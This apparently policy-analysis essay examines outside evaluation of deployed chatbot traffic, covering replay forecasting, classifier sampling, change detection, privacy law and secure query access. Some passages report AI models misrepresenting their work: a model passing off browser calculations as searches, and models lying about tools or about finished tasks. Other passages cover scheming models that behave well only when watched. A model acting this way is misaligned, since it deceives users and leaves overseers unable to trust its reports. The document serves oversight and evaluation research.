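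Between early August and mid-September 2025, three faults in the systems Anthropic uses to run Claude made some of its responses worse. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across servers. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third sometimes discarded the most likely next word. In its post-mortem that September, Anthropic said its evaluations had not captured the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read while they looked for the cause.

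With query access, an evaluator could have counted how often answers to English questions contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, and might have found that fault within a day. The misrouted requests would have been much harder to find. Their answers were only somewhat worse, so the evaluator would have needed to know which server handled each request and to have had a reason to compare the servers. The institute's list of changes would not have prompted a retest, because Anthropic didn't know that anything important had changed. Anthropic's remedy was to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. An outsider could do much the same by sending test prompts to the public model, without seeing anyone's conversations.

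A model's behaviour varies after release even when it has no known fault. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models typically varied more during one release than it changed from one model to the next, though the largest changes came between models. Updates to system prompts explain some of the variation during a release, and shifts in what users ask may also contribute. An evaluator with only the pre-release results would not see those updates or shifts.

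### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Williams and colleagues' method, Deployment Simulation, addresses the first three problems before a model reaches the public. They take random conversations that users had with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next response. An automated search checks the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. AI graders then count how often each known kind occurs to forecast how often it will occur after release. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real traffic to check the forecast.

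The researchers studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. They left out business customers' ChatGPT accounts and everything sent through the API, so the forecasts would not cover a service like the pharmacy's assistant.

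GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the replays as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. The forecasts made from the replays were fairly accurate. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is like predicting 15 cases in 100,000 when the true figure is 10. There were only 13 cases in which the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Both methods missed the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2.

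A simpler forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one, was harder to beat. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their method would beat it before seeing any results for GPT-5.4. The replays were closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the simpler forecast was often about right. Developers most need to know about the larger changes, and where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were closer in 8 of 11 categories.

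The researchers had also improved their method and revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before looking at the outcomes. So the test was blind, but the forecasts were not made entirely before the release.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later analysis showed that the automated search would have found it before release. This is the best evidence so far that replays can expose a failure nobody had listed. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the live system, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error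 in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

Copying the live system is hardest when a model uses tools. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on real files and networks could cause the harm the replay is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. At first, a judge model comparing real and simulated continuations picked the simulated one as real only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

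### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who were given free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through three GPT-5-series models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

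That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll extended the comparison to five models and found that WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold.

The averages hide much larger errors in six categories related to agentic work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting what the model has finished. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages. As more people use models as agents, collections like this will become less representative of real traffic.

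The replay results strengthen the case for outside access. The best forecasts came from recent private conversations, and OpenAI could measure the error in forecasts from WildChat only because it had the real rates. A researcher who replays WildChat through a model from Anthropic or Google gets a forecast but can't tell how wrong it is.

On the other hand, an evaluator needs less access if the developer runs replays. The developer could publish its forecasts before release, and afterwards the evaluator could use query access to count the same failures with the same graders. That would check the developer's claims without anyone outside the company reading the conversations. But it would not cover everything, because users may ask a more capable model for things they never asked the old one, and a replay made before release can't include a fault the developer introduces a month later. OpenAI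 also says its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### What tests do better

The most important advantage of a test is that nobody gets hurt. If a model gives a parent the wrong dose for a child, the mistake appears in a log of real use only after the parent has received it. A developer that finds the fault in a test can fix it or delay the release.

Tests can also reveal abilities that users haven't tried. Few people ask a chatbot to help make a pathogen, so a month of harmless traffic may only mean that nobody asked. A tester can ask directly, try hundreds of variations, and use a version of the model with fewer safeguards. This is why OpenAI considers ordinary evaluations better than replays for severe but very rare dangers.

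Tests also make it easier to compare companies. One company's users may mostly write code while another's want companionship or help with homework, so a difference in failure rates might reflect the users more than the models. Sheahan and Carroll gave the same 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the responses. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment with invented conversations, the two rankings were almost identical. A judge from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models, and both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. Even so, a feed of one company's traffic could not produce such a comparison.

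A tester can also change one detail and rerun the test, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did when they edited o3's reasoning. This isn't possible with logs alone, as the Hugging Face investigators found when they could not query the main model.

### Failures the public never meets

Some of the most serious failures may happen inside AI companies, where neither a test of the finished model nor a feed of public traffic would show them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how companies use their own models, describes one way a company might lose control of its AI, which is by unknowingly using a scheming model to automate its AI research or even to replace its safety researchers.

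Training may offer a better chance to catch scheming than the finished model does. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a schemer can escape detection in the finished model if it avoids visible misbehaviour while its developers are watching and they can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do unobserved. Signs of scheming may appear partway through training and then disappear from view. Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to test intermediate versions, inspect training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Much of this could happen during training, so it need not delay a release.

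Apollo Research thinks scheming is likely to be easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. It also intends to carry out assessments during training itself, so it has a stake in the idea. But its reasoning applies to public traffic at least as strongly as to tests. A model that behaves well because it expects developers to be watching would have the same reason to behave well with customers.

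According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer should be able to show that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect subversive reasoning. An evaluator could read every public conversation and still lack most of the evidence for these claims.

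## How would an evaluator read millions of conversations, and must it be live?

AI models would have to do nearly all of the reading. At two minutes each, a million conversations would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. Developers already use models to sort and summarise their traffic, and people read only a small share of it. Live data speeds up the discovery of a problem only to a limited extent, because the evaluator often has to wait for enough failures to distinguish a change from chance.

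### How the reading works

The best-documented system is Anthropic Insights, which Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes it under its original name.

An analyst first chooses a sample of conversations, usually at random but sometimes from a narrower set, such as those in which Claude operated a computer. A model reads each conversation and writes short answers to fixed questions, such as what the user wanted done. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and sorts the embeddings into groups. A more capable model then reads some answers in each group and writes a title and summary for the group. There can be thousands of groups, so the model also arranges them under broader headings for the analyst to browse.

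Nobody reads the conversations when Anthropic uses the system for research, but a few authorised employees can open those in a suspicious group when the company is looking for abuse. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff used the group to identify a coordinated operation and removed the accounts.

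Grouping by topic would not reveal the pharmacy assistant's wrong doses, because they would be scattered through a large group about children's medicines. The analyst would have to add a question about whether each dose was correct, and the model answering it would have to be able to identify wrong doses.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI that starts from users' reactions instead. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, but the code deleted entire rows, and only the user's annoyed reply revealed the mistake. Conversations like this were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. But the system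 could miss errors that users don't notice at the time, such as a wrong dose given to a parent in a calm, helpful answer.

Evaluators also have their own tools. Transluce makes Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and can use some of its own tools during its pilot at OpenAI.

### How accurate the summaries are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94 per cent of them in the right category, and 84 per cent of a second set about harmful subjects. People who compared 200 real conversations with their summaries judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. More recently, Anthropic checked coding sessions that its classifier had labelled as creating or changing code. Separate usage records showed code changes in more than 90 per cent of them.

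These figures mostly concern what a conversation was about, whereas a safety evaluator wants to know whether the model behaved badly. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original accuracy figures do not apply to such judgements. It also says the descriptions tend to overstate problems. Claude may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", and if asked to find a fault in every conversation, it will. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, so a group can grow or shrink without any change in what users do.

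Anthropic therefore recommends counting with fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", and using the groups to understand what each category contains.

The judges are getting better. Sheahan compared three OpenAI models and found that the newer ones matched human experts' severity ratings more closely and were better at finding real failures without raising false alarms. The oldest, o1, was not good enough for the job. Someone still has to check the judges, as GPT-5.6 Sol's reading errors in the Hugging Face investigation showed.

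### What happened when outsiders tried it

In 2026, a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR used Anthropic Insights for their own research. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups received counts and summaries but no conversations. This delayed access to summaries is the closest that outside evaluators are publicly known to have come to studying production traffic. The data excluded business customers and everything sent through the API, so a service like the pharmacy's assistant would not have appeared.

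Wording the questions was difficult. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not do this because every new set of results needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat instead, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. According to Anthropic, some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model.

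The work was also slow. The partnerships began in February, and the first findings came out in August. Anthropic's staff checked every group summary by hand before releasing it, and the researchers had about 60 days to analyse what they received. A live feed would have saved little time, since most of the time went on preparing questions and on reviewing and interpreting outputs.

### A hundred real cases among 100 million

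Suppose 100 million conversations contain 100 real cases of some serious failure. A classifier catches 99 per cent of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless conversations. It correctly flags 99 conversations and wrongly flags about 100,000, so only about one flag in a thousand is real. Checking every flag for two minutes would take more than 3,300 hours. If 100 million conversations arrive every day, the checking would need over 400 people.

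The obvious remedy is to have a slower, more capable model reread only the flagged conversations. Suppose this second stage keeps 95 per cent of the real cases and removes 99 per cent of the false alarms.

| Who has checked the conversations | Real cases left | False alarms left | Hours for people to read the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier only | 99 | 100,000 | 3,300 |
| Second model that clears 99% of false alarms | 94 | 1,000 | 36 |
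| Second model that clears 90% of false alarms | 94 | 10,000 | 340 |

Five people could read the remainder in the middle row in a day. The last row shows what might happen if the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first. A second model is therefore most useful when it works differently from the first. For instance, Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful. Tamkin and colleagues discovered this by having a different model rate how concerning each conversation was and looking for groups of conversations where its ratings disagreed with the classifiers.

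The comparison also revealed conversations that the classifiers had missed. They flagged only 31 per cent of the conversations in one group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the rest may have been harmless, but assuming a catch rate of 99 per cent is probably too optimistic for many kinds of failure.

Careful sampling can reduce the work further. Suppose people have time to read 5,000 conversations. If they choose them at random from all 100 million, they have about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing even one real case, but if they choose at random from the first classifier's flags, they will find about 5 real cases.

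Stratified sampling does better by dividing the flagged conversations into layers and reading more from the layers where real cases are likely. Suppose the 2,000 flags with the highest scores contain 80 of the 99 real cases. Readers who read all of those, plus 3,000 of the remaining 98,000, will find about 81 cases. They read only about one in 33 conversations in the lower layer, so they can estimate the total by counting each case found there as 33. The estimate will typically be off by about 25 cases, compared with about 45 for a simple random sample of the flags. Williams and colleagues propose using this method in future to estimate how often failures occur when they are too rare for their replays to catch, such as one in 10 million conversations.

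Neither method shows how many cases the first classifier missed. If people read 5,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing, the classifier could still have missed as many as 60,000 cases among the 100 million. It missed only one in this example, but no practical random sample could show that. It is better to measure the catch rate on conversations whose correct labels are already known. Sheahan's test set for the AI judges, for example, combined real traffic with conversations in which testers had tried to provoke failures, and contained far more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does.

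### How quickly a doubling becomes visible

To notice that failures have become more common, an evaluator has to tell a real rise from a run of bad luck. Factories have long used a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", to detect when a machine starts producing more faulty parts. It keeps a running score *S* and updates it after each count *x*:

new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *x* − *k*)

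The allowance *k* lies between the normal count and the count the evaluator is worried about. While failures stay at their normal level, *S* keeps falling back to zero. If failures rise and stay high, *S* climbs, and the alarm goes off when it passes a limit *h*. A lower limit gives faster detection but more false alarms.

Suppose graders check a random 100,000 responses a day and normally find 20 failures. That rate is realistic, since Williams and colleagues found that hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The best value of *k* for detecting a doubling is the normal count divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 29. With *h* at 5, a day with 31 failures raises the score to about 2, and a second day with 33 raises it to about 6 and sets off the alarm, though neither day would have done so alone.

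With live data, the score goes up by 1 at each failure and falls steadily by about 1.2 an hour in between. The table shows how long a doubling takes to detect, on average, if the evaluator accepts about one false alarm a year. (Where the daily or weekly totals are large, a simple limit on each total works as well as the running score, and the table uses one.)

| Failures found per day, before → after | Live data | Daily totals | Weekly totals |
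|---|---|---|---|
| 200 → 400 | 3 hours | 17 hours | 4 days |
| 20 → 40 | 21 hours | 30 hours | 5 days |
| 1 → 2 | 10 days | 10 days | 12 days |

When failures are common, live data cuts the delay in detecting a doubling of failures from most of a day to a few hours. When the evaluator normally finds one failure a day, live data is no faster than daily totals and only two days faster than weekly ones, because there are so few failures to count. Checking ten times as many responses would help more, because the evaluator would find ten failures a day and could detect a doubling in under two days.

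A better grader would save more time than a faster feed, because false alarms delay detection. If the graders wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of the 100,000 responses, they add about 100 false alarms a day. If real failures then double, the daily total rises from 120 to 140, and even with live data the evaluator needs more than three days to detect the change instead of 21 hours.

The calculations assume a constant normal rate, but the rates Williams and colleagues measured often changed during a single release. An alarm set as above would therefore probably go off more than once a year, often for harmless reasons. The evaluator could raise the limit or, where two versions are running at the same time, compare them directly. Someone also has to decide how large a change matters. Brundage and colleagues note there is no consensus on this for AI systems, and advise auditors not to overreact to every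 change a company makes.

### When minutes matter

Live data is useful for catching a faulty update. Suppose an update doubles the pharmacy assistant's dangerous doses from 200 to 400 a day, and the evaluator runs a reliable check on every conversation. With live data, about 25 extra people would receive a dangerous dose before the alarm went off, compared with about 140 with daily totals and nearly 800 with weekly ones. This benefit depends on someone being ready to withdraw the update as soon as the alarm goes off.

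An attack in progress, such as someone using a model to break into a hospital's network, is even more urgent. Even one case needs a response, so counting failures doesn't help. The developer's classifiers can flag the conversation and its staff can suspend the account. An outside evaluator who sees the same flag has to call the developer, and may not have had time to check whether it is one of the thousand false ones. The evaluator can probably do more good by checking afterwards how quickly the developer noticed the attack and what it did. That requires accurate times in the logs, but not a live feed.

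Other problems develop slowly enough that a weekly sample can catch them. To learn whether a model gives one group of users worse advice than another, an evaluator needs many comparable conversations, and it matters little whether they are an hour or a week old. The same is true of gradual drift in a model's tone or accuracy.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to detect. OpenAI's graders found responses encouraging it at a rate of about 13 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 32 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. A weekly sample would have caught an increase of that size. But a person may become dependent over months of conversations that each look harmless. To see this, an evaluator would have to follow the same users over time, and receiving unconnected conversations faster would not help. The Anthropic pilot did not allow evaluators to follow users, because each study drew its own random sample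 from a fixed period.

An evaluator also needs fast access more at some times than at others. Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of conversations after it first let Claude operate computers in October 2024, and also in the months before that year's American elections. An evaluator could do the same, with live data for a week or two after each release or major update and weekly samples the rest of the time. The live data would cover the period when a faulty update is most likely, but would not cover faults in the systems that run the model, like those that degraded Claude in August 2025.

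### Money and people

Computing is cheap for short conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 of them for $48.81, almost all of it spent on having a small model read each one. At that price, 100 million would cost about $49,000. The estimate uses 2024 prices and assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation (a token is a word or part of a word). An AI agent's work session can be far longer. At 100,000 tokens per session, the same calculation gives about $2,500 per 100,000 sessions, and graders that reason at length before answering would cost more.

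So far the developers have covered these costs. Anthropic paid for its three partners' runs, and OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing. That keeps the work affordable for a nonprofit, but the developer's budget limits how much traffic the evaluator can check.

Staffing is likely to be the tighter constraint. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes at least five employees, since a week has 168 hours and some staff will be ill or on holiday. METR has six people at Anthropic in total. Gomez and colleagues, writing about internal audit teams, say that continuous auditing also needs a large initial investment, engineers to maintain it, and technical skills that such teams often lack. The automated tools need auditing too, which could in principle lead to an endless chain of audits. But automated checks spare the developer's staff from repeated requests for records and interviews. Gomez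 and colleagues see continuous auditing as a useful addition to periodic audits rather than a substitute for them.

### Would outsiders only repeat the developer's work?

Developers already monitor their own traffic, and they have more staff, richer data and the power to fix what they find. An outsider running the same classifiers on the same conversations would mostly get the same results and double the total cost. This is a good argument against building a complete second monitoring system outside the company.

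It is a weaker argument against outside access in general. METR's proposal for the 2026 pilot resembled a study that Anthropic's economists were already doing, but Anthropic found the overlap valuable because METR could draw its own conclusions from similar data. Anthropic also says that putting the two teams in touch improved both projects. It has an interest in the programme's success, but it was also paying for the duplicated work and so had reason to complain. The company adds that its partners pursued research it would not have thought to design. The Stanford group, for example, found that in over half of conversations people handed Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

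Checking a developer's monitoring also takes much less work than repeating it. An evaluator could take a few thousand conversations that the developer's system had cleared, mainly on subjects where mistakes would be most serious, and have a different company's model grade them. Where the model disagreed with the developer's system, a person would decide which was right. The evaluator could do this monthly on stored logs. This would give an independent estimate of how often the developer's monitors miss problems, which the developer can't credibly provide itself.

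## Can evaluators study conversations without exposing the people who had them?

Evaluators can study conversations without exposing users if they only need counts. For example, an evaluator could learn how often a model recommends a dangerous dose without anyone outside the developer reading a conversation. Finding out what went wrong in a particular case is harder to do privately, because somebody usually has to read what the user and the model wrote.

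### What users stand to lose

People tell chatbots things they might hesitate to tell a colleague or a doctor. A parent describes a child's symptoms, an employee asks whether to report a manager for fraud, and an engineer pastes in their company's unreleased code. OpenAI has warned that its logs often exceed 5,000 words and may contain addresses or passwords, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

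Removing names from text doesn't always hide who wrote it. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries with a number in place of each username, and New York Times reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. A long conversation about someone's illness, job and family probably reveals more than a list of searches.

Users may also hold back once they know that outsiders can read their conversations. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. I expect a smaller effect here, because a safety evaluator is much less threatening than an intelligence agency. But a parent who doesn't ask about a medicine may guess the dose. The evaluator would also be studying traffic that its own access had changed.

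### What the law and the contracts allow

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a lawful basis for each use of personal data, such as consent, a legal duty, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh. The company must also state its purpose when it collects the data, and may not later use the data for an incompatible one. Scientific research with suitable safeguards counts as compatible. Whether a safety evaluation is scientific research probably depends on who does it and whether they publish. Health data needs a further justification, such as explicit consent, so a legitimate interest alone wouldn't be enough for the pharmacy's conversations.

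These duties still apply after the developer removes names if someone could reasonably work out who the people are. The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the same records may be personal data for a company that can link them to individuals, but not for a recipient who realistically can't. The ruling helps an evaluator who receives well-cleaned records, but some conversations, such as a parent's detailed account of a child's illness, may be impossible to clean that well.

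The GDPR also makes it harder for evaluators to be independent. An evaluator who decides what to investigate in the data, and why, takes on legal responsibility for that use and needs its own lawful basis. The easiest route is to treat the evaluator as a contractor, since developers' privacy policies generally let them share data with contractors who process it on their behalf, but these contractors must follow the developer's instructions about the data.

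The developer is usually a contractor to its business customers. The pharmacy decides what happens to parents' questions, and the developer may handle them only as the pharmacy instructs. The pharmacy would therefore have to agree before an outside evaluator saw any of them, and would probably have to tell the parents. A developer with thousands of business customers could write this permission into its standard contract, but hospitals, banks and law firms might refuse to sign.

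Some customers have bought a stronger promise, zero data retention, which leaves the developer with nothing to hand over. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve its logs in 2025, OpenAI told API customers that the order did not affect those with zero data retention. Customers who paid to keep their data away from everyone may reject even a program that counts failures without storing anything.

OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes plans to encrypt ordinary users' ChatGPT messages on their devices so that even OpenAI can't read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and a small team would see only cases of serious misuse or critical risk. Under such a system, neither the developer nor an evaluator could draw a random sample of readable conversations.

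Breaking a privacy promise can also lead to a lawsuit. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that OpenAI misled them by letting outside companies review conversations without users' consent. The claim is unproven, but it would give any developer's lawyers a reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access to conversations.

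### Twenty million conversations in the New York Times case

The best test so far of forcing a developer to share its logs is a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over its use of millions of news articles, and other publishers joined. They wanted the ChatGPT logs to find out how often the model reproduced their work.

In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting logs that might be relevant. *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, by Willison, explains that the order covered temporary chats, as well as API outputs that OpenAI used to delete after 30 days. The case was about newspaper articles, but the order overrode OpenAI's promise to delete the data of people who had no part in it. OpenAI later got the order relaxed, so users could again delete their conversations.

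The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), they asked the court for 120 million in July 2025, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October, OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

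The sample was a random selection of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and excluded business and API customers. Only the publishers' outside lawyers and their technical consultants could see it. OpenAI (2025) objected that, as the publishers conceded, more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims. That leaves fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI compared the order to letting plaintiffs in a suit against Google go through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

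The judges thought users were protected well enough by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing order restricting how the lawyers could use the evidence. They also thought the unrelated conversations could matter, because OpenAI's fair use defence depended partly on how people normally use ChatGPT. Similarly, a safety evaluator needs ordinary conversations, because without them it can count failures but can't tell how common they are. National Law Review adds that a party who receives only the other side's search results can't check that they are complete or try a different search.

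Ten days after Stein's ruling, Wang called the redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo them quickly and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). The publishers later put the number of automatic redactions at about 19 billion, according to a Russian news report (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). That would average 950 per conversation.

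In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) says they relied partly on a recent deposition of an OpenAI employee. The publishers say OpenAI had held two sets of de-identified conversations, of about 10 million and 78 million, since before the lawsuit, and had already searched them for copied text while telling the court that such searches were extremely difficult. They also accuse it of deleting or compressing billions of logs that it should have kept. OpenAI calls the accusations of concealment false and says the publishers want users' irrelevant conversations.

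It is unclear whether the court has ruled on that request. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the main copyright question was still undecided at the start of November.

A developer wanting to share logs with evaluators could cite the judges' reasoning about safeguards. But Wang could order OpenAI to start again when it removed too much, while an evaluator working under a voluntary agreement could only ask. The process was also far from real-time, since even the newest conversations were about a year old when Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them.

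### Removing details and hiding small groups

A program can remove identifiers by searching each conversation for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, then deleting them or replacing them with labels. But the evaluator may need a detail that could identify someone. A child's weight might help identify a family in a small town, but an evaluator needs it to check whether a dose of medicine was right. The program could keep the weight and remove the names of the town and the pharmacy, but someone would have to decide in advance what the evaluator will study. A general-purpose tool will probably remove too much or too little.

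Removing identifying details can also leave private information in place. *OpenAI slams court order* quotes a filing in which OpenAI said its tool wasn't meant to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone, such as a reporter's work on an unpublished article.

The speed of anonymisation needn't be a serious obstacle. The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI estimated it would need about 12 weeks to anonymise the 20 million conversations, or roughly 240,000 a day. At that rate it could easily keep up with the 1 per cent stream of 20,000 medicine conversations a day in the earlier example, but not with all 2 million a day.

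A developer can avoid releasing text by publishing only counts, and it can withhold any count that covers too few people. Anthropic's Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. This protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides rare failures from the evaluator. If the minimum is 50 users and the model recommends a dangerous dose to 12 parents of premature babies, the evaluator won't see those cases.

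Minimum group sizes also don't stop an evaluator from learning about one person by comparing two answers. Suppose an evaluator asks how many users in a town mentioned a certain illness and gets 80, then asks for the same count without users over 90 and gets 79. Both groups are above the minimum, but comparing the answers shows that one person over 90 mentioned the illness. A developer could check for such pairs of questions by hand, but there are soon too many combinations to check.

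### Sending the question to the data

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains how query access could work with PySyft, the nonprofit's software. The developer puts the real log on a server, along with a fake log with the same layout. The evaluator downloads the fake log, uses it to write an analysis program, and submits the program for approval. If the developer approves it, the program runs on the real log and the evaluator downloads the result.

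The dose-checking program from the pharmacy example could run this way. It could include an AI model that grades the answers, so the evaluator would get a judgement on every conversation without reading any of them.

The drawback of fake data is that it doesn't contain surprises. If the invented parents all give weights in kilograms, a program that works on them may misread every real weight given in pounds, and the evaluator might never find out why its figures look odd. Anthropic's partners had a similar problem with questions they had tested on WildChat.

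Approval also has a drawback, because it can reveal secrets the evaluator needs to protect, such as its test questions and methods. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that a developer that knows how its model will be measured may adjust the model to suit. They describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. Query access creates this problem because the evaluator needs facts about private logs, while the developer wants to inspect the evaluator's program before running it.

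Secure enclaves are a partial solution. An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted so that the rest of the machine, and even its owner, can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, so outsiders can send it data that only the chip can decrypt. The chip also produces a hash that identifies the software it is running, which the developer and the evaluator can both check before sending anything in. If they agree on a program that releases only a total, the developer could supply the logs and the evaluator its confidential reference cases without either seeing the other's material.

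Even with an enclave, the developer and the evaluator still have to agree on what the evaluator's program may release, and trust that the chip has no flaw. A developer can't safely approve a program without knowing anything about it, because the program might copy out conversations disguised as a result. The developer could accept a secret program if a fixed filter let out only one number at a time. An enclave also can't verify that the developer gave it the complete log.

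OpenMined has tried its tools on social media companies' recommendation systems and, with the UK AI Security Institute, on a test of an AI model. Neither involved chatbot conversations, so it's unclear how well the approach would work on long, messy text, where writing a good question takes several attempts.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends combining such technology with on-site work and legal agreements. That paper is about access to a model's internals, as is most of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that Google supported. But two of the dangers the second report lists, stolen passwords and access that continues after an evaluation has ended, apply directly to logs. Its remedies include giving evaluators only the data they need and setting an end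 date for their access.

### Adding noise to a count

Enclaves protect the data while a program is using it, but the program's answer may still reveal something about one person, as happened with the question about the town. Differential privacy addresses this by adding a random amount to each answer, large enough to hide any single user's contribution but ideally small enough to keep the overall figure useful.

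Take two versions of a log, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one user's conversations appear in only one of them. A method of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers *S*,

Pr[answer from *D* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer from *D′* is in *S*].

When ε is small, each answer is almost equally likely whether or not a given user's conversations are included, so seeing the answer tells you little about that user. For a count, the standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is *c*/ε, where *c* is the most conversations one user can add to the count. The chance that the noise exceeds *t* in either direction is e^(−*t*ε/*c*).

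Suppose the developer counts at most 5 conversations per parent and chooses ε = 0.5. The scale is then 5/0.5 = 10, and the noise stays within 30 of zero 95 per cent of the time. If the evaluator asks just one of the following questions, it would see roughly this:

| Question | True answer | Where the published answer falls 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous doses in a day, before the faulty update | 200 | 170 to 230 |
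| Dangerous doses in a day, after it | 600 | 570 to 630 |
| Dangerous doses in one small town that day | 2 | −28 to 32 |
| Dangerous doses given to one named parent | 0 or 1 | about −30 to 30 |

The method shows the trend well. An increase from 200 to 600 is obvious, and the added noise is no larger than the normal daily variation in a count of 200.

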